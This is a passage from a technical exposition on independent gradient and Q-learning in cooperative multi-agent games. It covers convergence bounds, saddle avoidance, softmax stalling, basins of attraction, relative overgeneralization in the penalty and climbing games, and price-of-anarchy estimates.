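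The bound is a worst case and can be very large in games with long horizons. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ alone is a million, and M may make the bound larger still. The bound also applies to the average over the run, so it does not guarantee that the last joint policy has a small gap. If the team stops at a randomly chosen step, its squared gap is at most 3ε² with probability at least two thirds.

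In practice, agents have to estimate their gradients. In the sample-based method in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, the agents first keep their policies fixed and play for a while, and each uses its own actions and rewards to estimate the value of its actions given the others' current policies. Then all the agents take one gradient step, discard their old estimates because their teammates' policies have changed, and repeat the process. Each agent also takes random actions with a small probability so that it keeps collecting data about all its actions.

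The number of samples this method needs grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the permitted gap ε multiplies it by 64. Leonardos and colleagues independently obtained the same exponents, 2 with exact gradients and 6 with samples, using a different estimator. The proven constants are far too pessimistic to predict how many samples are needed in practice. In one experiment in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, two agents moved around a three-by-three grid and were rewarded only when they stood together in the upper-left or lower-right corner. They came close to an equilibrium within 300 gradient steps, each based on 10,000 steps of play. A small gap remained because the agents had to act randomly a tenth of the time.

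### Peaks and saddles

*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that the strict equilibria of a Markov potential game are exactly the strict local maxima of its potential. In the penalty game, the two good corners are strict local maxima with a potential of 10, and the centre is one with a potential of 2. Gradient play that starts close enough to any of the three will converge to it.

At a fully mixed equilibrium, every agent uses all of its actions with positive probability. Unless the potential is constant, such an equilibrium is a saddle point, so some policy changes increase the potential. With two agents and no states, each agent's actions all earn the same payoff against the other's policy, so a change d₁ by one agent alone has no effect, and neither does a change d₂ by the other alone. If both change together, the payoff changes by an interaction term that is linear in d₁ and in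 d₂. If that term is negative, reversing d₂ makes it positive.

The taxis have such an equilibrium at p = q = 1/2, with a payoff of 1.5. If the first taxi changes its probability by x and the second by y, the payoff becomes

U = 1.5 − 2xy

The payoff falls if the taxis move towards the same trip and rises if they move towards different ones.

In a second experiment in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, two agents repeatedly choose between two networks. They receive 2 when both are in the first network, 1 when both are in the second, and nothing when they are apart. The game has at least one fully mixed equilibrium and 13 strict ones. A run that began very close to the mixed equilibrium moved away from it. Runs from random starting policies reached different strict equilibria with different total rewards. In each run the total reward rose at every step and the equilibrium gap went to zero,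 though the gap sometimes grew along the way. The final gap therefore does not distinguish the equilibria with higher total rewards from those with lower ones.

### Why random starts avoid saddles

Gradient play stays at a saddle if it starts there, and it also reaches the saddle from some other starting points. For the taxis, as long as both probabilities stay between 0 and 1, each step multiplies p + q − 1 by 1 − 2η and p − q by 1 + 2η. The sum p + q therefore approaches 1, while any difference between p and q grows, so the taxis end at the saddle only if they start with p = q. These starting points form a line across the square of possible policies. A line has no area, so a random start misses it with probability one, but identical copies of one policy start on it.

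In *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) prove a general version for strict saddles, where the surface curves up in some directions, down in others, and is flat to second order in none. They show that the starting points leading to a strict saddle lie on surfaces with fewer dimensions than the whole space, like the taxis' line. These surfaces have zero volume, so even agents that start at random within a tiny ball around the saddle will almost surely leave it. They extend the result to agents with noisy but unbiased gradient estimates. They conclude that in a potential game, gradient play that converges will almost surely converge to a local optimum of the potential.

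The theorem requires small steps and an open set of parameters that the updates never leave. Action probabilities do not meet the second condition, because projecting them back to valid values can map a whole region of starting points to the same point. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, obtained a related result for replicator dynamics, which act on the probabilities directly. Under these dynamics, an action's probability grows at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the agent's current average. They showed that in linear congestion games and in networks of coordination games, all but a zero-volume set of starting points lead to equilibria that are stable under small disturbances.

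A stable equilibrium can be mixed, but it must pass a test that Panageas and Piliouras call weak stability. If two agents randomise and one is then fixed on one of the actions it uses, the other must remain indifferent between its own actions. The mixed equilibria of the penalty game fail this test. In the one with expected payoff 5/3, for example, A strictly prefers a0 if B is fixed on b0.

These results do not limit how long the agents spend near a saddle. With η = 0.1, the taxis that started 0.01 apart needed 26 steps to split up, and they need 76 if they start a millionth apart. More importantly, avoiding saddles rules out only the unstable equilibria. The poor equilibrium at the centre of the penalty game is a peak, so a random start can still lead to it.

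### Softmax policies can stall where there is no equilibrium

Most policies in practice, including those of neural networks that choose among discrete actions, use a softmax. The agent has an unrestricted number θ(a) for each action and chooses action a with a probability π(a) proportional to exp(θ(a)), as in Boltzmann exploration with a temperature of 1. This always gives valid probabilities, so the agent never has to project. The drawback is in the gradient. In a game without states, the slope in θ(a) is

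∂U/∂θ(a) = π(a) · A(a)

where A(a), the advantage, is the expected payoff of action a minus the agent's current average payoff. The factor π(a) makes the slope tiny for any action that the agent rarely takes, however good that action is.

Suppose both taxis serve the work trip with probability 0.001. Either one could raise the payoff by about 0.997 by switching to work, so they are far from an equilibrium. Under direct parameterization, the slope of U in p is 0.998. Under softmax, the slope in the parameter for "work" is 0.001 × 0.997, or about 0.001. The softmax slope goes to zero as the policies approach any deterministic joint policy, whether or not it is an equilibrium, because the action that an agent always takes has an advantage of zero and every other action has a probability of zero.

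Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, measure the problem with a quantity c(θ). It is the probability that an agent gives to its currently best actions, in the state where that probability is lowest. They prove that

equilibrium gap of agent i ≤ (√|Aᵢ| · M / c(θ)) · (length of agent i's gradient)

where M now stands for the largest value of one divided by a state's visiting frequency. A short gradient is good evidence of a near-equilibrium if c(θ) is large, but it is almost no evidence if c(θ) is tiny. For the two taxis, c(θ) is 0.001. At an exact stationary point, c(θ) is 1 if the joint policy is an equilibrium and 0 if it is not.

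Zhang and colleagues show that softmax gradient play eventually reaches an equilibrium, provided every state gets visited and the stationary points are isolated. They consider the second condition conservative but could not prove convergence without it. Their bound on the number of steps grows as 1/(c²ε²), where c is the lowest value c(θ) takes during the run. No positive lower limit on c holds for all games and starting points, so the bound can be arbitrarily large. Earlier work they cite found that c can be exponentially small in the number of states, even if the agent starts by choosing uniformly among its actions.

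Natural gradient play rescales each step to undo the distortion that softmax causes. In a game without states, each agent multiplies the probability of every action by exp(ηA(a)) and then normalizes the probabilities. At the taxis' near-deterministic policies, this changes the log-odds of the work trip by 0.998η per step, about 500 times as much as ordinary softmax gradient play does. The bound improves to 1/(cε²), but it still depends on the constant c.

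To remove c, Zhang and colleagues add a log-barrier term to each agent's objective:

Uᵢ + λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s), summed over all states s and agent i's actions a.

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as any probability approaches zero, so the term pushes the agent away from deterministic policies. The term adds λ − λ|Aᵢ|πᵢ(a | s) to the slope. With λ = 0.003, the added slope for the taxis' neglected work trip is about 0.003, three times the slope from the payoff. Each agent can compute the term from its own policy, so the agents still don't need to communicate.

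With the barrier and a uniform starting policy, the bound grows as 1/ε² and does not depend on c, and the proof does not assume that stationary points are isolated. But the bound does depend on the square of the largest action count, or on the count itself if the agents use natural gradients. The barrier also changes the result slightly, because agents that can never rule out an action cannot settle exactly on a pure equilibrium. Entropy bonuses, which are more common in practice, also discourage deterministic policies. Zhang and colleagues chose the barrier because they could prove more about it, and they do not claim that it works better.

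One experiment compared all four methods on a common-payoff game without states, with three actions for one agent and two for the other. Both agents started with uniform policies. Natural gradient play without the barrier stalled from about step 100 to step 400, when the gradient was close to zero but the policies were not close to an equilibrium. Ordinary gradient play without the barrier stalled in a similar way over a longer run. Adding the barrier made both methods converge faster, but to policies slightly off the equilibrium.

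The first agent's estimates explain the delay. At the start, its second action did much better than its third against the other agent's policy, so natural gradient play quickly moved nearly all the probability to the second action. Around step 70, after the other agent had changed its behaviour, the third action became slightly better, but by then its probability was almost zero. This reversal cannot happen to an agent learning alone in a game without states, because the average payoffs of its actions never change order. The barrier keeps some probability on each action in case the order changes. It can also make natural gradient steps numerically unstable, because they then divide by the action's probability, and Zhang and colleagues had to cap the size of each update.

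### The best rates so far

Later work has mostly reduced how much data the agents need. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) reviews the progress for sampled policy gradients in Markov potential games, from 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε⁵ and then to 1/ε⁴·⁵ with less noisy gradient estimates. For natural policy gradients, it lists an improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) reaches 1/ε⁴ if the agents have a simulator that they can restart from any state and joint action, and 1/ε⁵ if they can learn only from their own play. The agents estimate each gradient from a batch of runs, and with the simulator they do not need forced random actions. The results also cover some objectives that are not sums of rewards. For instance, a team of patrol robots may need to divide its time among locations in fixed proportions. The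 robots then have to tell each other how often they visit each location.

| Result | What the agents use | Growth of the bound | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradient play in stochastic games*, Leonardos and colleagues | Exact gradients | 1/ε² steps | 4 times |
| The same two papers | Sampled play | 1/ε⁶ samples | 64 times |
| Barakat and colleagues | Exact gradients | 1/ε² steps | 4 times |
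| Barakat and colleagues | A simulator | 1/ε⁴ samples | 16 times |
| Barakat and colleagues | Their own play | 1/ε⁵ samples | 32 times |
| Natural gradient result listed in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* | Natural policy gradients | 1/ε steps | 2 times |

The exponents alone do not fully rank the bounds, because the bounds contain different constants. *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* (2024) gives a natural gradient bound that does not depend on the number of actions. This bound still contains the constant c and requires stationary points to be isolated. It covers the average gap over a run, not the gap of the final policies.

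All these results assume that every agent sees the state. Jordan and Kamgarpour remove this assumption for agents that each control their own local state and affect each other only through rewards. Each agent bases its actions on a short window of its recent observations and actions. In every round, it estimates which action is best for each window and shifts only part of its probability to that action, because shifting all of it could make the agents cycle. The method works if old observations soon stop mattering for what an agent believes about its state, and if learning covers the windows that good policies would encounter. The amount of data needed then grows somewhat faster than any polynomial in 1/ε, but not exponentially with the number of agents.

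Every convergence rate in this literature bounds the equilibrium gap. A faster method reaches some equilibrium sooner, but these rates don't limit how far that equilibrium is from the team optimum.

### When an equilibrium must be team-optimal

Since a team-optimal joint policy is always an equilibrium, every equilibrium is team-optimal if they all have the same payoff. This condition holds for the taxis with one permit each, because their only equilibrium is for the first to serve work and the second to serve home. With both permits, the taxis have two equilibria worth 2 and one worth 1.5, so the condition fails. This failure is harmless in practice because the equilibrium worth 1.5 is a saddle. In larger games, it is hard to show that all equilibria, or all stable ones, have the same payoff without finding them.

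The other route is the concavity condition from team theory, under which U is differentiable and concave in all the agents' decisions together. Suppose that no agent can raise U alone at x = (x₁, …, xₙ). A concave function lies below its tangent plane, so for any other joint decision y,

U(y) ≤ U(x) + Σᵢ ∂U/∂xᵢ · (yᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ U(x)

The second inequality holds because each term of the sum is the slope in a direction that one agent could take alone, and none of these slopes is positive. Therefore, no joint decision y is better than x.

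Radner proved in 1962 that this reasoning extends to static teams, in which each agent observes something about the world before deciding and no agent's decision affects what another observes. If the payoff is concave and differentiable in the joint decision, then under some technical conditions, any set of decision rules that no agent can improve by changing only its own rule is optimal for the team. Two power stations that receive different forecasts of the same demand are an example, if they share a quadratic cost for missing that demand.

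Both conditions are needed. For example, two people might lift the ends of a table to heights x and y between 0 and 1. Their shared payoff is the height of the lower end, min(x, y), which is concave but has a kink wherever x = y. At x = y = 0.3, neither person can raise the lower end alone, although together they could raise it to 1.

Concavity of the payoff in each agent's decision separately is also not enough. Mazumdar and colleagues give a family of quadratic games that show this, including one with the common payoff −x²/2 − 2xy − y²/2. The payoff is 0 at x = y = 0, and either agent makes it negative by moving alone. If they move together to x = 1 and y = −1, the payoff is 1, and it grows without limit as they go further in the same direction.

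Finite games with randomised policies have the same problem. Their expected payoff is multilinear, meaning it is linear in each agent's probabilities when the others' are fixed. Suppose two agents' choices interact, so that what one gains by changing its action depends on what the other does. When both change their policies, the payoff contains a product of their changes, like the term −2xy for the taxis. This product curves the payoff downwards along one combination of changes, but if one agent reverses its change, the payoff curves upwards, which a concave function never does. The expected payoff is therefore concave only if no agents interact, meaning that the payoff of each joint action is a sum of separate terms, one for each agent. So Radner's condition excludes every finite game in which coordination matters.

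### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Radner's theorem can fail even with a quadratic payoff if one agent's decision affects what another observes. Witsenhausen showed this in 1968 with a two-agent problem that is usually stated in costs. A point starts at a random position x₀, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Agent 1 sees x₀ and moves the point by u₁ to x₁ = x₀ + u₁. Agent 2 sees x₁ with added normal noise of standard deviation 1 and makes a guess u₂ of where the point is. Both agents want to minimise the expected value of

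0.04 u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²

Agent 1 observes without noise and can move the point for a small penalty. Agent 2's observation is noisy, but making a guess carries no penalty.

In one equilibrium, both agents use linear rules. Agent 1 moves the point to 0.958 times its starting position, and agent 2 guesses 0.958 times what it observes. Neither agent can do better by switching alone to another rule, linear or not. The expected cost is 0.96, the lowest that any pair of linear rules can achieve.

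The agents can do far better by changing their rules together. Agent 1 moves the point to +5 if it started on the positive side and to −5 if it started on the negative side. Agent 2 then guesses +5 or −5 to match the sign of its observation, which the noise almost never changes. Agent 1's moves cost more than before, but the total expected cost drops to about 0.404. Rules with more than two target positions reduce it further.

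For any fixed x₀ and noise, the cost is convex in the two numbers u₁ and u₂, so its negative is a concave payoff of the kind that Radner's theorem requires. The difficulty is that agent 2 applies its rule to an observation that already contains u₁. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the two rules and v is the noise, agent 2's guess is

u₂ = γ₂(x₀ + γ₁(x₀) + v)

One rule is nested inside the other, and the expected cost is no longer convex in the pair of rules. Agent 1's move shifts the point and also sends agent 2 a signal about its position, which is useful only if agent 2 knows how to read it. If agent 2 could see x₀ directly, agent 1 would not need to signal. It could leave the point where it was, agent 2 could guess x₀, and the cost would be zero.

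## Predicting which equilibrium the learners reach

Every strict equilibrium attracts gradient play that starts close enough to it, so in a game with several strict equilibria the outcome depends on where learning starts. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which a learning rule ends at that equilibrium. For two agents with two actions each, a short calculation gives the basins exactly, and the better equilibrium always has the larger basin. Adding a third action can make learning from typical starting policies end at the worse equilibrium.

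### Two agents with two actions

Suppose two agents each choose "high" or "low". Both receive 10 if they both choose high, 2 if they both choose low, and −c if their choices differ, where c is zero or positive. If the agents choose high with probabilities p and q, the expected payoff is

U = 10pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q) − c[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

and its slopes are

∂U/∂p = (12 + 2c)(q − s) and ∂U/∂q = (12 + 2c)(p − s), where s = (2 + c)/(12 + 2c)

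An agent is indifferent between its actions when its partner chooses high with probability s. If the agents' probabilities of choosing high, p and q, are both above s, both rise to 1, and if both are below s, both fall to 0. If one is above s and the other below, the agents adjust in opposite directions, and it is not obvious which equilibrium they reach.

Adding and subtracting the two slopes settles it. The quantity p + q − 2s grows in proportion to itself, while the difference p − q shrinks. The agents' policies therefore draw together while their sum moves away from 2s, on whichever side it started. The line

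p + q = 2s

separates the two basins. The same line applies to gradient play with discrete steps if the step size is below 1/(12 + 2c).

Since s is below 1/2, the starting points under the line form a right triangle with two sides of length 2s and an area of 2s². If every pair (p, q) is equally likely at the start, the learners reach the better equilibrium with probability 1 − 2s².

| Penalty c | s | Share of starts that reach 10 | Average final payoff |
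|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.944 | 9.56 |
| 10 | 0.375 | 0.719 | 7.75 |
| 100 | 0.481 | 0.537 | 6.30 |

Neither equilibrium incurs the penalty, but independent learners mismatch before they reach one. A heavier penalty therefore makes "high" riskier for an agent whose partner is still undecided. As c grows, the better equilibrium's share falls towards one half but never reaches it.

### Why the better equilibrium is also the less risky one

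John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared equilibria by payoff and by risk. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent at least as high a payoff as any other equilibrium. In a two-agent game, the risk-dominant of two equilibria is the one with the larger product of the agents' losses from deviating alone. If the agents have interchangeable roles, this is the equilibrium whose action does better against a partner who picks each action with equal probability.

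The two criteria can select different equilibria. In the Stag Hunt that Panageas and Piliouras analyse, two hunters get 5 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 4. A hunter who switches alone loses 1 when both were hunting stag and 2 when both were hunting hare. Multiplying the two hunters' losses gives 1 for stag and 4 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant even though both hunters get more when they hunt stag together.

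This disagreement cannot occur in a common-payoff game with two agents, two actions each and two strict equilibria. Let the equilibria pay a and b, with a > b, and let the other two cells pay m and n. Deviating alone from the better equilibrium costs one agent a − m and the other a − n. At the worse equilibrium, the losses are b − m and b − n. All four losses are positive because both equilibria are strict, and a > b, so

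(a − m)(a − n) > (b − m)(b − n)

The better equilibrium is therefore always risk-dominant. It also has the larger basin under gradient ascent. If p and q are the probabilities of the actions that make up the better equilibrium, the separating line is

p + q = (2b − m − n)/(a + b − m − n)

The right-hand side is below 1 because b < a, so the better equilibrium's basin covers more than half of the square of starting points and includes the point where both agents choose each action with equal probability.

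The Stag Hunt differs because a hunter who abandons the stag still gets 4 and does not share the partner's loss. Panageas and Piliouras show that under replicator dynamics, the hunters' policies follow the same paths as in a common-payoff game that pays 2 for hare together, 1 for stag together and 0 for a mismatch. Subtracting 4 from a hunter's payoff whenever the partner hunts stag converts the Stag Hunt into this game without changing any comparison between the hunter's own actions. The learners therefore behave as if hunting hare together were the better outcome.

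Noisy learning can favour the equilibrium that maximises a game's potential, even when another equilibrium pays more. Garrido-Merchán calculates that in a Stag Hunt with equilibria worth 4 and 3, one noisy learning rule settles on the potential-maximising equilibrium, worth 3, with probability 0.99995 as the noise vanishes. In a common-payoff game, the payoff itself is a potential, so this bias would help the team.

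### How a third action reverses the result

In the penalty game, the two good corners yield 10, the centre yields 2, and agents that aim for different corners receive k. Against a partner who picks each of its three actions with probability 1/3, a corner action yields (10 + k)/3 on average and the middle action yields 2/3. The middle action is better when k is below −8.

With k = −10, for example, the corner actions earn an average of 0 against a uniform policy and the middle action earns 0.67. Gradient play from uniform policies therefore moves both agents towards the middle action, which keeps earning more than the corners until they reach the equilibrium with payoff 2. Comparing the equilibria in pairs does not predict this. An agent loses 10 by deviating alone from a corner equilibrium to the middle action, and 2 by deviating alone from the middle equilibrium to a corner action, so the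 products of the two agents' losses are 100 and 4 for every k. The pairwise comparison leaves out the third action, and the penalty k arises only when one agent plays that action.

Claus and Boutilier devised a second game, the climbing game, in which learning passes through several joint actions before it stops:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
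| **a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The optimum is (a0, b0), with a payoff of 11. The other pure equilibrium, (a1, b1), has a payoff of 7. The average payoffs against a uniformly random partner are as follows.

| Agent | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| B | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |

At first A favours a2 and B favours b2, so they mostly receive 5. While A keeps playing a2, B does better with b1 and the payoff rises to 6. Once B mostly plays b1, A does better with a1 and the payoff rises to 7. Learning stops there because the payoff drops to −30 if A alone tries a0 or B alone tries b0.

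Even a gradual joint move towards the optimum fails. If both agents shift probability δ from their middle action to their first one, the expected payoff is 7 − 74δ + 78δ². This payoff falls as low as −10.6 and does not return to 7 until δ is about 0.95.

The actions a2 and b2 do not belong to any pure equilibrium, yet they determine which equilibrium the learners reach. Without them, each agent would have two actions and the payoffs would be 11, 7 and −30. Gradient ascent would then reach 11 from 55% of starting points, including uniform policies.

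Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralization. The agent prefers an action that does tolerably well with many partner actions over one that does best with the right partner action. Independent learners are prone to it because their estimate of the best action's value includes the rewards from every mismatch that occurred while the partner was exploring.

The climbing game remains a standard test, and *QSIM* (2026) uses it with the rows reordered. The paper describes the outcomes with payoffs 5 and 7 as local optima, but only the one with payoff 7 is an equilibrium, because B can improve on 5 by changing only its own action.

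More agents make the problem worse. Suppose that n agents with five actions each get a bonus G if they all push a boulder, a penalty of c if only some do, and 0 if none do. If the other agents choose uniformly at random, they all push with probability 1/5ⁿ⁻¹. Pushing then has a positive expected payoff only if G is more than 4 times c with two agents, or more than 124 times c with four.

Similar obstacles appear in larger test environments. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) studies tasks such as pushing a boulder together and foraging for food that takes several agents to collect. In most of the paper's games, the expected gradient at the start of training pointed away from the optimum, because agents were unlikely to cooperate by chance and were penalized for trying alone.

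### Claus and Boutilier's experiments and theorem

Claus and Boutilier used Q-learners with Boltzmann exploration. In the penalty game, they varied k from 0 to −100 and averaged the results over 100 trials. The closer k was to 0, the more often the learners reached a good corner. At k = −100, early exploration made both corner actions look so bad that the learners were almost certain to end at the centre.

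Claus and Boutilier plotted this result for joint-action learners and reported the same general pattern for independent learners. They ran the climbing game for 2,500 interactions, starting at a very high temperature of 10,000. The learners followed the path from 5 to 6 to 7 and stayed at 7.

They also stated a convergence theorem that covers both kinds of learner, under four conditions:

- The learning rate α shrinks over time, with Σα infinite and Σα² finite.
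- Each agent tries each of its actions infinitely often.
- Every action always has a positive probability.
- The probability that an agent picks anything other than its currently best-looking action tends to zero.

Let Eₜ be the probability that the agents play a pure equilibrium at time t. Then for any positive δ and ε,

P(|Eₜ − 1| < ε) > 1 − δ for all sufficiently large t

Claus and Boutilier give the argument informally, and the climbing game illustrates it. If the agents mostly play a joint action that is not an equilibrium, one of them will eventually find a better reply while the other stays put. Once they are at an equilibrium, only many exploratory moves in quick succession could dislodge them, and such runs become ever rarer. The theorem does not imply that the agents are more likely to reach the equilibrium worth 11 than the one worth 7.

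Convergence can also be slow. Exploration decreases over time, so each later step along the path takes longer than it would have at the start. The learning rate also shrinks, so new evidence changes the estimates less and less.

Observing the partner's actions helped surprisingly little. Joint-action learners had a small advantage in the matching game, which Claus and Boutilier attribute to larger differences between these learners' estimates. The larger differences made exploration favour the action with the highest estimate slightly more.

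In the climbing game, the extra information can even cause a delay, because after B switches from b2 to b1, A has to see b1 often enough to outweigh its long record of b2. In preliminary experiments, Claus and Boutilier found it useful to base beliefs only on recent play.

Joint-action learners at the centre of the penalty game have recorded that a corner yields 10, but their usual averaging rule does not use this information. In a test with k = −10, Claus and Boutilier instead scored each action by its best possible payoff, weighted by the estimated chance that the partner would make the matching choice. The learners then converged to a good corner every time, whereas the usual rule sometimes led to the centre.

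### When sampling noise decides

Basin calculations assume exact gradients, but real learners estimate them from a limited number of plays, and the estimates can point the wrong way. Corrado and Hanna illustrate this with a game in which two agents get 12 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one that chose A gets 0 and the other gets 6. Against a uniformly random partner, A earns 6 on average and B earns 4, so the expected gradient favours A.

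Now suppose the agents play four times. One chooses A, B, A, B and the other chooses B, A, B, A. Each agent tries both actions equally often, but their actions never match. In this sample A earns 0 and B earns 6, so both agents shift towards B.

Noise of this kind matters most near the boundary between two basins. In the two-action game with payoffs of 10 and 2, agents that start with uniform policies have p + q = 1. With no penalty, the boundary is the line p + q = 0.33, far from the starting point. With a penalty of 100, the boundary is p + q = 0.96, so a small error in one update can move the agents into the other basin.

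To isolate the effect of sampling error, Corrado and Hanna used games in which the expected gradient initially favours the optimum, rescaling the rewards where necessary. They trained agents 100 times on each game with MAPPO, a common policy-gradient method, and some runs still ended at a worse equilibrium. They then had a central program choose the joint actions during data collection, favouring those that had occurred less often than the agents' policies implied. The success rate rose by 15 percentage points in a small grid world, 19 in boulder pushing and 10 in foraging. Since the program changed only the data, not the learning objective, this is good evidence that sampling error had caused many of the failures.

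### Worst-case and average-case losses

Computer scientists often use the price of anarchy to measure how much payoff is lost when agents decide separately. In a common-payoff game with positive equilibrium payoffs, it is the optimal payoff divided by the worst equilibrium payoff. This ratio can be arbitrarily large. If two agents each receive w > 1 for matching on one action, 1 for matching on the other and 0 for a mismatch, the price of anarchy is w.

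Panageas and Piliouras proposed weighting each equilibrium by the volume of its basin of attraction. Their average price of anarchy is the optimal payoff divided by the expected final payoff from a uniformly random start. They calculated it for replicator dynamics, which natural gradient play with softmax policies approximates when the steps are small.

The calculation relies on a quantity that stays constant while the agents learn. In a two-action matching game with indifference point s, it is

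s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p) − s ln q − (1 − s) ln(1 − q)

This quantity is zero at the mixed equilibrium, so it must be zero at every starting point that leads there. These points form the boundary between the two basins. For w = 2, which gives s = 1/3, the boundary is the curve p(1 − p)² = q(1 − q)² without the diagonal p = q. Panageas and Piliouras found that the better equilibrium's basin covers 0.736 of the square and the worse one's the remaining 0.264. They proved that the highest average price of anarchy over all values of w is between 1.15 and 1.21. If a central agent plays the same matching game with any number of partners at once, the average price of anarchy is at most 1.42.

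The learning rule also changes the basins of attraction. With w = 2, gradient ascent reaches the better equilibrium from 1 − 2/9 (0.778) of starting points, compared with 0.736 for replicator dynamics. *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* (Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this comparison for potential games with two actions per agent and interchangeable roles. Gradient dynamics have a higher average payoff than replicator dynamics exactly when the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant, as it always is in a common-payoff game. In that case, the paper also bounds the average price of anarchy under gradient dynamics by 2.

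Sakos and colleagues then simulated matching games with up to 20 actions per agent. They sampled 100 games of each size and ran each from 1,000 starting points. With ten actions, the average price of anarchy was 1.13 for gradient dynamics and 1.22 for replicator dynamics, and the highest values in any sampled game were 1.20 and 1.38.

These figures are reassuring only for games like those tested, in which every mismatch had a payoff of 0. In such games, the action with the highest matching payoff also has the highest average payoff against a uniformly random partner, so relative overgeneralization does not arise. The penalty and climbing games lack this property, and their equilibria worth 2 and 7, respectively, attract learners that start from uniform policies.

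Results for random games are more mixed. In *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games*, Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024) studied two agents with K actions each that rank all K² joint actions in the same random order. A joint action is an equilibrium if it is the best of the 2K − 1 in its row and column of the payoff table, so the expected number of equilibria is K²/(2K − 1), or roughly K/2. The agents take turns switching to their best reply until neither can improve.

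For large K, the average rank of the equilibrium the learners reach is (e − 5/2)K, or about 0.218K. With K = 100 actions, that is about 22nd best of 50 equilibria. An equilibrium picked at random would rank about 25th on average, so the learners do only slightly better than chance. They reach the best equilibrium from about e/K of starting points, or 2.7% here, and the worst from about 1%.

But even a middling equilibrium in such a game is a good outcome. By the formulas of Collevecchio and colleagues, when each player has 100 actions, the 22nd-best equilibrium is about the 29th best of all 10,000 joint actions. With K actions per player, the worst equilibrium is very unlikely to rank much below K ln K, which is about 460th here. These results concern best replies rather than gradient steps. They also concern random games, where the best joint action is no more likely than any other to share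 a row with heavy penalties, whereas in many real tasks the actions needed for the best outcome do the most harm when a partner fails to cooperate.

Some of the worst equilibria in the literature attract almost no learners. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) examines textbook congestion games, in which agents choose resources such as roads and each resource gets worse as more agents use it. In the standard examples used to prove how high the price of anarchy can be, the worst pure equilibrium is a saddle whose basin has zero volume. In one example with three agents, it repels learners from every starting point at which all agents randomise.

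This happens because the examples contain exact ties, so agents at the bad equilibrium are indifferent between staying and leaving. Suppose two agents in a common-payoff game each get 10 if both choose high and 0 otherwise. Both choosing low is an equilibrium, because neither agent can raise the payoff alone. But if the agents choose high with probabilities p and q, their expected payoff is U = 10pq, so gradient ascent raises p and q until both reach 1, unless both start at exactly zero.

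The result of Piliouras and colleagues does not extend to strict equilibria such as the centre of the penalty game, which always attract nearby policies. If both choosing low gives a payoff of 0.1 instead of 0, that outcome becomes a strict equilibrium with a price of anarchy of 100, but its basin covers only 0.02% of starting points. With a penalty of 100 for mismatches, the basin grows to 45% while the price of anarchy remains 100.

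### Estimating basins by sampling starting points

Exact formulas for basins of attraction exist for only a few small games. For other games, one can run the learning rule from many random starting policies and count how often it ends at each equilibrium. Each run should continue until the equilibrium gap is close to zero, because learners can stay near a saddle for a long time and seem to have settled. Runs that end at different joint actions with the same payoff can count as one outcome if only the payoff matters.

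If a fraction x of n independent runs reaches a given outcome, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its basin's share is

x ± 1.96 √(x(1 − x)/n)

In the two-action game with c = 10, the true share is 0.719. An estimate from 100 runs has a margin of error of about 0.09, and one from 1,000 runs has a margin of about 0.03. A simulation that misses 0.719 by more than this margin probably contains an error, so this game is a useful check before trying a larger one.

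A small number of runs can miss equilibria that the learners sometimes reach, possibly including the team optimum. If ten runs all end at the same payoff, up to 26% of runs could still end at a different one, at 95% confidence. That limit falls to 3% with 100 runs and 0.3% with 1,000.

The distribution of starting policies matters as much as the number of runs. Drawing an independent exponential random number for each of an agent's actions and dividing each number by their sum samples uniformly from all policies. But neural-network policies usually start with nearly equal probabilities for all actions. In the two-action game with c = 100, starting this way raises the better equilibrium's share under exact gradients from 54% to almost 100%, because uniform policies lie just inside its basin. In the penalty game with k = −10, starting policies close enough to uniform all lead to the centre.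 A basin estimate therefore predicts training results only if the sampled policies resemble the team's actual starting policies.

When the payoffs are known, it is worth training from each starting policy twice, once with exact gradients and once with gradients estimated from play. If both runs end at the poor equilibrium, the starting policy lies in its basin of attraction, and larger batches will not help. If only the run with estimated gradients ends there, sampling error is responsible, and larger batches should make that outcome less common.

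## Learning rules that discount a teammate's mistakes

Relative overgeneralization arises because a partner's exploration lowers an independent learner's estimate of the best action. But the partner will explore less later, so a low payoff early in training is weak evidence of what the action can eventually yield. Several learning rules for independent learners therefore give low payoffs less weight than high ones. Their weakness is that a low payoff can also be due to chance, which an independent learner cannot easily distinguish from a partner's mistake.

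### Four update rules

In the earlier Q-learning example from the penalty game, with k = −10 and α = 0.1, agent A played a0 twice. It received 10 the first time and −10 the second, because its partner switched from b0 to b2. Ordinary Q-learning moved A's estimate for a0 from 0 to 1 and then to −0.1. Each of the four rules below responds differently to the same two payoffs.

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced distributed Q-learning, which never lowers an estimate:

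Q(aᵢ) ← max(Q(aᵢ), r)

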